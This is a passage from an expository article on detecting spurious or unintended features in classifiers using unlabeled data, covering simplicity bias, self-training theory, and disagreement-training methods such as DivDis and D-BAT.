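# Using unlabeled data to detect spurious or unintended features in learned models

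## Spurious features and what unlabeled data can reveal

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into categories. In machine learning, its makers collect examples labeled with the right answer, and a training procedure fits a sorting rule to them. The fitted rule can give right answers for reasons nobody intended. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list cases that researchers have caught, including a model that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo and one that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by markers that differed between hospitals.

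An unintended feature is a property of the input that a model uses but its makers did not mean it to use. A spurious feature is an unintended feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Ordinary testing tends to miss spurious features because makers usually test on examples held back from the same collection. If a model relies on copyright tags in its training photos, the test photos have the tags too, so accuracy stays high until the model is used on photos from another source. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. A classifier that has learned to detect drains does well on that set but worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

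Unlabeled data, meaning examples without the correct answer attached, offers some help. It is usually cheap to collect and can come from the setting where the model will be used. It is less obvious what this data can reveal without the answers, and that depends on how training picks a feature.

### How training settles on a feature

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a model's many numerical weights θ to minimize the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) over n labeled examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the right answer on each example. Training changes the weights slightly to lower the average loss, then repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the model's outputs and not on why they are right, so two rules that produce the same outputs on all n examples have the same average loss.

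The standard illustration is a thought experiment from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A network is trained to tell cows from camels on photos in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It then fails on cows at the beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The nearest real evidence is in Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, which shows a commercial image tagger identifying a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but returning "water" and "beach", with no "cow", for a cow on the shore. To measure the problem beyond single photos, the same researchers trained a classifier on wildlife pictures from fixed cameras in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% on new pictures from the cameras it had trained on and 41% on pictures from other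 cameras in the region. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these rates to 8% and 20%, but the second was still more than double the first. The scenery is therefore probably only part of the problem, since lighting and camera angle also change from place to place.

Training can produce a model that relies on the landscape even though the animal is in every photo. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even where more complex ones fit as well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs if it uses that feature alone. Its experiments included images made by placing a handwritten digit above a photo of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was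 enough to tell the two classes apart. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy. After the digits were shuffled among the images, the networks' scores no longer separated the classes at all, but shuffling the vehicles changed nothing. The vehicle half was still learnable, since one of these networks scored 95.4% when trained on vehicles alone.

The bias can lower accuracy even on familiar data. In a synthetic task, Shah and colleagues made a simple feature predict the label 95% of the time and several complex features predict it every time. The networks still used the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy, although the same networks reached 100% once the experimenters removed that feature. For networks with one hidden layer trained on a stylized dataset, gradient descent provably ends with a weight on the simple coordinate roughly √d times the weight on the complex one, where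 d is the number of input dimensions. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for data that a straight boundary can separate.

With enough data, a network may learn a more complex feature instead of the simplest one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Writing down a rule takes L bits, and correcting its imperfect predictions takes an average of D more bits per example, so the total over N examples is L + N × D. Suppose, with invented figures, that a background rule takes 100 bits and an animal rule 1,000, and that the background misleads often enough to add 0.3 bits per photo while the animal rule adds none. The totals are equal when 100 + 0.3N = 1,000, at 3,000 photos. The background rule gives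 the shorter description below that number, and the animal rule does above it. On colored handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues compared the dataset sizes at which their theory predicts a switch with the sizes at which networks did switch, and found a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help, because with enough of it the networks switched from the digit's shape to an intricate watermark that predicted the label better in training but was useless in a new setting.

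If the background never misleads in training, D is zero for both rules. The totals then stay at 100 and 1,000 however large N becomes, so more data of the same kind cannot change which rule has the lower total.

### One hundred unlabeled photos

Suppose a model learns from labeled photos, the source data, in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. An animal rule ("cow if the animal is a cow") and a background rule ("cow if the ground is grass") both fit these photos perfectly. The animal rule is the intended rule, meaning the one the model's makers wanted it to learn, but the source data alone gives no reason to choose it.

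D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out examples from the same source. They tested working systems in image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. Models that differed only in the random seed used for training had matching held-out scores but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them. They distinguish this from failures in which the training data rewards the wrong feature, as with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around lesions they find suspicious. The ink may carry knowledge that is not visible in the skin, in which case the most accurate model on that data has to use it. In the cow photos, a rule based only on the animal would be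 perfectly accurate, but training does not favor it over other rules that score equally well.

Now add 100 photos from the place where the classifier will work. Nobody has labeled them. They are the target data, and they happen to contain the following:

| Photo | Number | Animal rule answers | Background rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 40 | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | 40 | camel | camel |
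| Cow on sand | 10 | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | 10 | camel | cow |

The rules give different answers on 20 of the 100 photos. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this share the mix rate, which is 0.2 here. Some papers report the complement, 0.8, as the "spurious ratio". A model that uses the background rule would get 80 of the 100 photos right.

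The new photos expose an ambiguity that the source data hid completely, but they do not resolve it. The training procedure receives the labels only as 0 and 1, and a survey team that wanted to sort photos by terrain could have assembled the same collection, with 0 for grassland and 1 for desert. For that team, the background rule is the intended one. Since both teams have the same labeled and unlabeled photos, any procedure that works from those photos alone must return the same rule to both, and that rule will be wrong for one of them. Adding a built-in bias toward the more complex feature, for example, would help the team sorting by animal but give the terrain team the wrong rule.

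Counting the "cow" answers wouldn't help the makers choose a rule either. Even if they knew that half the target animals were cows, each rule labels exactly 50 photos "cow".

Choosing between the rules requires outside information. In Lee and colleagues' version of the example, one labeled photo of a cow in the desert is enough when there are only two candidates. A third rule, based perhaps on the brightness of the sky, might agree with the animal rule on that photo, and then someone has to label another. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes more generally that underspecified problems need more task-specific information, and that accuracy on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose among the candidates.

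The 20 photos are still useful because they narrow the problem. Lee and colleagues point out that two rules that agree on every target photo can count as one for practical purposes, however different their inner workings. The makers need to ask only about the photos where the candidates differ, and can skip the other 80. But they need both candidates to find those photos, because a background classifier alone will label all 100 without any sign of a problem. If the target photos had contained only cows on grass and camels on sand, a mix rate of zero, the ambiguity would have gone undetected.

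### Complete and incomplete correlation

In the example, the spurious correlation is complete because the spurious feature and the label agree on every source photo. If even a few labeled photos showed cows on sand, the correlation would be incomplete, and those photos would be evidence against the background rule.

Researchers often create both complete and partial spurious correlations on purpose. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive explainer from 2022, compares cat and dog classifiers. One was trained on photos in which every cat, and no dog, had a watermark in the corner. It performed as well as a normal classifier on similar test photos but labeled almost everything a dog when the watermarks were removed. Another was trained on photos in which half the cats had watermarks. It had to learn something about the animals to recognize the unmarked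 cats, but it still sometimes used the watermark. *SpurBreast* (2025) creates a complete correlation in real breast MRI scans by dividing patients so that every training scan with a tumor comes from patients with one property, such as a particular ethnicity, and every scan without a tumor comes from patients with another.

When the correlation between a spurious feature and the label is incomplete, the labeled data contains exceptions that a method can find and give more weight. Daniels and colleagues observe that most earlier work relies on this. When the correlation is complete, the labeled data has no exceptions, so they have to come from the target data, where they are unlabeled.

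### Two meanings of "unlabeled"

A photo of a cow on sand can have both a class label, "cow", and an attribute annotation, which records whether a given spurious feature is present (here, "grass: no"). Papers use "unlabeled", "unsupervised" or "without labels" when either one is missing, so a reader needs to check which one each paper means before comparing their results.

In the cow and camel example, the 100 photos have neither class labels nor annotations of the spurious feature. Lee and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues both work in this setting. *Just Train Twice* (2021) works in a setting where much less is missing, since every training example has a class label and only the spurious feature is unrecorded. If a model calls a labeled cow a camel, the label reveals the mistake, which hints that something about the photo is unusual. This clue is unavailable when the photos have no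 class labels.

Attribute annotations are often missing because someone must first suspect the feature, then go through the data and mark it. Delzer and Bender found that many correction methods depend on these annotations, which hinders their practical use. Even methods that train without annotations may use extra information later. Lee and colleagues note that earlier methods, including *Just Train Twice*, use labeled target data to tune their settings.

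### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of the evidence in this field comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

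A group is the set of examples that share both a class label and the presence or absence of a spurious feature. Here, class and background define four groups of very unequal size. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) reports that 73% of the training images are landbirds on land, 4% are landbirds on water, 1% are waterbirds on land and 22% are waterbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

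The correlation in the original dataset is thus incomplete. Later researchers also use a version with no exceptions in the training data, which *AIM* (2025) calls Waterbirds-100%. This version is a different problem from the original, despite the similar name.

With groups this uneven, average accuracy conceals a good deal. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Here is an invented test on 100 images:

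| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 70 | 69 | 98.6% |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Waterbird on water | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The model's average accuracy is 94% (94 of 100), but its worst-group accuracy is 40% (2 of 5). Because the table has only five waterbirds on land, one more correct answer among them would raise the worst-group figure to 60%. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by putting half of each class on each background in the validation and test sets, which gives those sets a mix rate of 0.5. They then computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. Real projects rarely have such balanced sets. Delzer and Bender kept the correlation in their validation data, as it would be in practice, and found that there were too few rare-group examples to choose reliably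 between models.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The network fit these exceptions without learning a rule that generalized to new ones, so a few counterexamples in the labeled data don't guarantee that a model will learn the intended rule.

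Waterbirds was made for studying how training goes wrong, and its images of birds pasted onto backgrounds look unlike ordinary photos. *SpurLens* (2025) used the dataset to test multimodal language models, which answer questions about images without any training on Waterbirds, and still found marked gaps in accuracy linked to background. It warns that the odd look of the images may account for some errors. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts that arise naturally, such as assuming that someone carrying ski poles is skiing. On 124 photos involving such shortcuts, 15 models scored between 15% and 38%, below the roughly 41% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores overstate the problem, because the photos were picked from questions that one of the models, GPT-4o, had answered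 wrongly. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. The study does show that broad training on varied images had not removed the problem by 2025.

### Activations and probes

Everything so far uses only the photos a model takes in and the answers it gives. Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the many thousands of intermediate numbers it computes while processing a photo. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from those numbers. To build one for grass, a researcher collects some photos marked as with or without grass, records the network's activations on each, and fits a classifier that predicts from the activations whether grass is present. Google PAIR mentions similar classifiers for concepts like "whisker" and "paw".

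A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about grass, but not that the model uses it. Likewise, a network that answers by background may still carry information about the animal. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites earlier work in which researchers recovered the intended features from such networks by retraining only the final layer on target data. Showing that a model uses a feature requires a reliance test, which checks whether changing only that feature changes the model's output. For example, one could move the same cow from grass to sand and see whether the answer changes. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, builds this distinction into its definitions by treating the attributes that the trained model exploits as a possibly smaller subset of those that correlate with the label in the data.

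Researchers can use unlabeled data for this in three ways. They can adjust a model by training it further on target photos, using its own predictions as the labels. They can train several classifiers to agree on the labeled photos of cows and camels but disagree on the 100 unlabeled photos, so that the classifiers learn different rules. Or they can leave the model unchanged and run unlabeled examples through it to see what it responds to.

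## When self-training removes a spurious feature

In self-training, a classifier trains further on its own guesses, called pseudo-labels, for unlabeled photos. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proved that under certain conditions this shrinks the model's reliance on a spurious feature toward zero. The result is surprising because if the classifier calls a cow on sand a camel, further training on that answer should entrench the mistake.

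### Pseudo-labels and entropy

Their classifier is linear. Each example has a signal x₁, which determines the label in the target data, and a spurious feature x₂. (Both can be vectors, but single numbers are enough to follow the argument.) The classifier computes a score t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A positive score means one class (say, cow) and a negative score means the other (camel). The score's distance from zero is the model's confidence. In the source data, x₂ correlates with the label. In the target data, it is independent of the signal and the label and follows a normal distribution centered on zero. A classifier with w₂ = 0 ignores the spurious feature, so the question is whether self-training moves w₂ to zero.

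Entropy minimization, a common form of self-training, adjusts a model's weights to lower the average entropy of its predictions on unlabeled examples. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is highest when the model gives both classes a probability of one half, and zero when the model is certain. For their proof, Chen and colleagues replace entropy with exp(−|t|), a simpler function of similar shape, where t is the model's score. This loss is 1 at a score of 0, about 0.14 at 2 or −2, and about 0.02 at 4 or −4. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so it falls as the model becomes more confident, whether or not the answer is right.

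Pseudo-labeling is equivalent here to minimizing exp(−|t|), where t is the model's score, as long as the model relabels the data after every training step. The pseudo-label y is +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one, so the loss for a labeled example, exp(−ty), equals exp(−|t|). For example, a score of −2 gets the pseudo-label −1 and a loss of exp(−2). The two losses also have the same slope at the current weights, so one training step on either changes the weights identically. Versions that train for many steps before relabeling can change the weights differently.

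A model could lower this loss by scaling up all its weights, which would make every score larger in magnitude without changing any answer. To prevent that, the procedure rescales the weight vector to a fixed length after each step.

### Why confidence can shrink the spurious weight

Self-training reduces w₂ because of the shape of exp(−|t|), even though the loss doesn't penalize w₂ directly. Suppose the signal contributes a score of 3 to each photo, and the spurious feature adds 1 to half of the scores and subtracts 1 from the other half. The average loss is (e⁻² + e⁻⁴)/2, or about 0.077. Without the spurious feature, it is e⁻³, or about 0.050. The spurious feature raises the loss on photos whose scores move toward zero by more than it lowers the loss on the others, so training can lower the average loss by reducing w₂.

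For photos in which the signal contributes nothing, the spurious feature reduces the loss. Adding or subtracting 1 moves every score away from zero, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.37. Photos with a strong signal therefore lower w₂ and photos with a weak signal raise it, so the outcome depends on the balance between them across the target data. If the spurious part of the score has a standard deviation of 1, Chen and colleagues' proof implies that any photo whose signal score is more than about 2.5 from zero lowers w₂.

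The theorem's assumptions ensure that the downward pull is stronger. The target examples must form well-separated clusters along the signal, each with a single peak and no abrupt edges. The source classifier must already be fairly accurate on the target data, and the signal part of its weight vector must be at least half as long as the whole vector. The spurious feature must also contribute little to the score at the start of self-training. The proof caps the variance of that contribution at 0.03, or less for some data, so its standard deviation is at most about 0.17.

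If these conditions hold, self-training brings the spurious weight below any chosen level ε. The number of steps grows with log(1/ε), so each halving of ε adds a fixed number of steps. The number of unlabeled examples needed grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving ε requires 16 times as many. This general theorem does not bound the final accuracy. For a narrower case, in which each class follows a normal distribution along a single signal, Chen and colleagues proved that self-training ends at the most accurate classifier of this linear form if the initial classifier's error is low enough.

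### Two ways to make reliance worse

The first failure case in the paper is a model that ignores the signal (w₁ = 0). If the spurious feature has a standard normal distribution, the average loss is 2·exp(w₂²/2)·Φ(−w₂), where Φ(−w₂) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −w₂. The loss falls from about 0.70 at w₂ = 0.5 to about 0.52 at w₂ = 1, so self-training increases w₂ even though accuracy stays at 50%. If the signal score were instead 3 on every photo, the same change in w₂ would raise the loss from 0.056 to 0.081.

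A model that ignores the signal would do so badly on target data that its makers might notice. The second case is harder to catch because the model is accurate and its average loss is low. As an invented example, suppose the signal gives 95% of photos a score of 10 or −10, on the correct side, and gives the other 5% a score of 0. The model gets about 97.5% of the photos right. Losses on the 95% are so close to zero that changing w₂ barely affects them, so the other 5% determine which way w₂ moves. Raising the spurious contribution from 0.5 to 1 lowers the overall loss from 0.035 to 0.026. The theorem excludes this case by requiring clusters that spread out gradually, so that some photos have scores far enough from 0 to be classified correctly but not so far that they stop affecting the weights.

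People often leave out the uncertain examples. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which studies medical imaging, describes this as the standard safeguard in test-time adaptation, where a model adjusts to a stream of unlabeled data while in use. Dropping the uncertain 5% would solve the second failure case. It would not help with a classifier that is confidently wrong about cows on sand, because those photos pass the filter. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether a prediction responds sensibly to changes in the input, some of which preserve the input's meaning and some of which do not. The method lowers entropy on the predictions it judges reliable and raises it on the rest. The extra information comes from whoever decides which changes preserve meaning.

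### Tests on digits and faces

Chen and colleagues also tried self-training on neural networks, which the proof does not cover. They colored handwritten digits so that each color went with one of ten digits 95% of the time in the source data but was unrelated to the digit in the target data. For a second test, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and selected source photos in which hair color always matched the person's labeled gender.

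| Task | Target accuracy before | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, with hair color as the spurious feature | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, 95% color correlation | 82% | 91% |
| Two groups of digits (0–4 and 5–9) | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits, 97% color correlation | 72% | 67% |

In the last row, raising the source correlation by two percentage points produced a weaker starting classifier, which self-training then made worse, as the theory predicts.

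The face result is encouraging because hair color perfectly predicted gender in the source photos. But the network must have learned to use something besides hair before self-training began. If hair color is unrelated to gender in the target photos, a rule based on hair alone would be right only about half the time, and the network was already right 81% of the time. Self-training therefore improved a rule that already combined hair with other features, and did not have to discover the intended rule. Training on the labeled source photos also continued during this test.

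Higher accuracy alone does not show that the networks relied less on color, so Chen and colleagues tested this for the two-group digit task. They kept each digit's shape fixed, varied its color, and recorded the average and spread of the network's scores. The theory predicts that self-training will move the average further from zero on the same side and narrow the spread. This happened for 9,251 of 10,000 test digits. Self-training corrected the network's answers for 349 digits, and the pattern held for 271 of them. The other 78 improved for some other reason. Another 86 digits went from right to wrong.

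### The cost of removing a feature

So far the aim has been to get w₂ to zero. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this can lower accuracy even when the spurious feature adds no information about the label.

Khani and Liang's smallest example has two ordinary features, z₁ and z₂, and the correct answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature s equals z₁ + αz₂, for a fixed number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and they assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in some settings. Without s, the model learns 2z₁ and gives z₂ no weight. With s, it learns z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is 1, using s brings the weight on z₂ closer to the correct value of 2, so removing s increases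 the error. If α is −1, using s moves that weight further from 2, so removing s reduces the error.

With three ordinary features, the same spurious feature can predict one unseen feature well and another poorly. Removing it then raises the error for people who vary mostly in the first and lowers it for people who vary mostly in the second. Khani and Liang prove that removal can raise or lower the error even when the data is balanced, so that the spurious feature and the label are independent in both training and test data. Removing one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another.

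In a test on CelebA, a small network was trained on 1,000 labeled photos to predict whether someone wears lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Self-training then removes that feature using 50,000 unlabeled photos. The full model, which uses earrings, pseudo-labels these photos, and a new model without access to the earrings feature learns from the pseudo-labels and the original labels.

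| Group | Share of photos | With earrings feature | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy by one point, but accuracy rose by almost 26 points for people with only earrings and fell by almost 11 for people with both. Whether removal is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for. Self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept most of the gain for the smallest group.

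In the linear theory, the self-trained model learns from the unlabeled data to reconstruct the spurious feature s from the other features, so its predictions match the full model's on every natural example. Changing s alone does not affect its predictions, but any unfairness in the full model's predictions carries over. In the CelebA networks, however, the gaps between groups did narrow. The method requires users to know the spurious feature in advance and be able to withhold it.

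### Putting an unstable feature to use

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues for keeping such features. It calls a feature stable if its relationship with the label is the same in every setting, and unstable if the relationship changes. An unstable feature may still be a good predictor within one setting if the model can learn the direction of the relationship there.

The method, Stable Feature Boosting, trains one classifier on stable features and uses it to pseudo-label the new setting. A second classifier then learns to predict those pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone. Its predictions need correcting because the pseudo-labels contain errors. If ε₀ and ε₁ are the pseudo-labels' accuracies on classes 0 and 1, then

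true probability of class 1 = (predicted probability + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Suppose shape identifies digits correctly 75% of the time in both classes, and 70% of the green digits in the new setting get the pseudo-label 1. The formula gives (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.9, so 90% of the green digits belong to class 1. For these digits, color now predicts the class more accurately than the shape classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels.

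This works because, within each class, the shape classifier's errors are unrelated to color. Without that assumption the correction is invalid in general, although the method still did well in one synthetic test that violated it. The shape classifier only has to do better than chance, but its probabilities must be accurate, so that about 70% of the digits it assigns a 70% probability of being in class 1 are in that class.

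On colored digits where the relationship between color and label reversed in the test setting, ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy. The stable classifier reached 70.6%, and adding color through pseudo-labels raised this to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labeled test data. The starting classifier also mattered in a simpler synthetic task. There, the ordinarily trained model had learned the unstable feature and scored 9.9%, and self-training on its own pseudo-labels didn't improve its accuracy. Stable Feature Boosting, which starts from the stable classifier, reached 89.2%.

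However, the method can find the stable features only if it has labeled data from several settings in which the unstable relationship differs. The makers of the cow and camel classifier have only one labeled dataset, so they cannot tell which feature is stable.

### When pseudo-labels share an error

Chen and colleagues advised practitioners to self-train on large, diverse unlabeled datasets. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) later qualified this advice in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They study a strong "student" model that learns from the pseudo-labels of a weaker "teacher", and vary the share of minority examples, such as waterbirds on land, in the teacher's labeled data and in the student's unlabeled data. In their linear theory, the student is sure to beat the teacher if the two shares match and there are enough pseudo-labels. The student's advantage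 tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares, and can vanish.

They found the same pattern with pretrained image models on Waterbirds and three other datasets. More minority examples in the unlabeled set helped the student when the teacher had learned from balanced data, but reduced the student's gain when the teacher had learned from skewed data. This is probably because a teacher trained on skewed data mislabels minority examples most often, so the student learns more mistakes from a set with more of them. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) describes a similar danger when a minority has far more wrong pseudo-labels than trusted labels.

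Liu and colleagues improved the student in 67 of 70 comparisons by retraining it on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that tolerates some wrong labels. With a skewed teacher, part of the benefit came from leaving out minority examples. This is a drawback because minority examples, such as unlabeled photos of cows on sand, are the ones that expose the ambiguity. The results do not contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem, which depends on relabeling the data after every step, because the teacher here labels the data only once.

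*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyzes repeated self-training in linear regression with more features than examples, where each round fits a new model to the previous model's predictions on fresh data. Early rounds remove noise and later ones erase signal, so the error first falls and then rises. With twice as many features as examples, a direction in the data with 25 times the variance of the others keeps 25/26 of its weight per round, while the others keep about half. The analysis doesn't include spurious features, but it shows that the directions with the most variance survive longest, and in a photo collection those could well correspond to the scenery.

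Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, help explain which wrong labels do harm. They study language models that answer each math problem several times and treat the most common answer as correct. They measured how closely the changes to the weights align with the changes that true labels would produce, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they flipped 20% of the true labels at random, the alignment stayed at about 1 because the errors canceled out across problems. When they flipped the same share by a rule, rejecting the longest correct answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the alignment fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by this rule, it fell to −0.13, so training moved the weights slightly away from the direction that true labels would produce.

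The models' own voting errors behaved like random errors. Errors from a spurious feature probably would not, because a background classifier's 20 wrong answers on the cow and camel photos all follow one rule. Even with scattered errors, voted labels helped less than true ones. After 20 training steps, voted labels had raised majority-vote accuracy on a standard set of math problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true labels had raised it to 84.5%.

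Longer training can make a model less accurate. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that if the most common answer to a problem stays the same, repeated training on it drives that answer's probability toward 1, whether or not it is correct. When they trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence, its answers changed between right and wrong on only three. On a large set of problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Training on problems the model got wrong sometimes corrected its answers to other problems, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that the rest of a training batch affects the answer to a problem far more than that problem's own label does.

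The evidence is mixed on whether to keep updating the pseudo-labels. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that training on labels from a fixed earlier version of the model was more stable than training on updated labels, with similar performance. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as updated ones but contributed much less of the useful change.

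### From the proof to a real collection

Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that self-training can remove a spurious feature without target labels, and identifies a mechanism that researchers can look for in real networks. It does not contradict the argument about the two teams that have the same photos but want different rules, because the theorem's assumptions supply the outside information. It assumes that the starting classifier already leans toward the intended feature and that only that feature divides the target data into separate clusters.

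The 100 cow and camel photos break these assumptions. Grass and sand form clusters as distinct as cows and camels do. The background is also not independent of the animal, because the mix rate is 0.2 and independence would require about 0.5. A classifier that goes by background could be confident about all 100 photos, including the 20 it gets wrong. Its self-training loss would then be almost zero, so it would keep classifying by background.

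The makers also cannot check the key assumption from unlabeled photos. In the digit experiments, self-training helped a classifier that started at 82% accuracy and harmed one that started at 72%. The makers would need labeled target examples to know which of these cases applies to their classifier.

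## Training classifiers to disagree

Disagreement training fits several classifiers to the same labeled photos and penalizes them for giving the same answers on unlabeled ones, whereas self-training adjusts a single classifier. If one classifier sorts the 20 mixed photos (cows on sand and camels on grass) by background, another has to sort them by something else, which could be the animal. The makers then choose between the classifiers by labeling a few photos or inspecting what each classifier responds to.

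Networks trained separately from different random starting weights usually learn similar rules. On a toy task with three predictive inputs, Lee and colleagues found that such networks all relied on roughly the same mixture of the three, whereas classifiers trained to disagree relied more on single inputs.

Three methods that force disagreement are DivDis (2022), D-BAT (2022) and ACE (2025). In each, training lowers a sum of two terms:

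loss on labeled source photos + weight × penalty on unlabeled target photos

The first term makes every classifier fit the labels, and the second makes their predictions differ. The methods use different penalties, which are designed to produce different amounts of disagreement.

### DivDis: independent answers

DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", is Lee and colleagues' method. It uses one network with several heads, which are output layers that share the rest of the network and each act as a separate classifier. A penalty that simply fell as the heads disagreed more would have a flaw, which Lee and colleagues point out: a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every photo but rely on the same feature. DivDis instead penalizes the mutual information between two heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

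I = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of answers. Here p(a, b) is the share of target photos on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head alone. Training uses averages of the heads' probabilities in place of these shares. If the answers are statistically independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b) and the penalty is zero.

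Suppose one head has learned the animal rule and the other the background rule. On the 100 target photos, both answer "cow" 40 times and "camel" 40 times, and they differ 10 times in each direction. Each head answers "cow" on half the photos, so p(a) p(b) is 0.25 for every combination. The penalty is

I = 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.19 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Two identical heads would score 0.69, so the penalty does favor the correct pair over two copies of the background rule. But the correct pair is not at the minimum. To reach zero, the heads would have to differ on 50 photos, 30 more than the two rules do. Those 30 would be ordinary cows on grass and camels on sand, so one head or the other would have to get each of them wrong.

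A head could also bring the mutual information to zero by calling every target photo a cow, since a constant answer gives no information about another head's answers. DivDis therefore has an optional second penalty, Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / p₀(a)], where p₀ is the share of each class that the makers expect, often copied from the source data. If they expect half cows, the penalty for a head that always answers "cow" is 0.69. With the same expectation, both penalties are zero for a head that gives each class a probability of one half on every target photo, so neither penalty requires firm answers. Daniels and colleagues, who developed ACE, consider this a weakness because such heads can learn blends of features instead of separate ones.

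Each training step takes a batch of labeled photos and a batch of unlabeled ones, computes the label loss and the penalties, and updates all the heads and the shared network together. This requires about twice as much computation as a step of ordinary training. On a two-dimensional toy task, both heads first learned roughly the same rule as ordinary training produces, and only later diverged.

### D-BAT: contradicting a first model

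Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. Their method is called D-BAT, for "Diversity-By-disAgreement Training". The first network learns from the labeled photos in the ordinary way, so it will probably pick the simplest feature. The second learns from the same labels, but pays a penalty on each target photo for agreeing with the first:

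A = −ln [p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the photo. The term in brackets is the chance that the models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. With more than two classes, D-BAT compares one model's predicted class with all other classes combined.

This penalty is meant to find the worst case. If some rule is right on both the source and the target data, the first model's error on the target photos can't exceed its disagreement on those photos with the most different rule that still fits the source labels. The second model is an attempt to find that rule.

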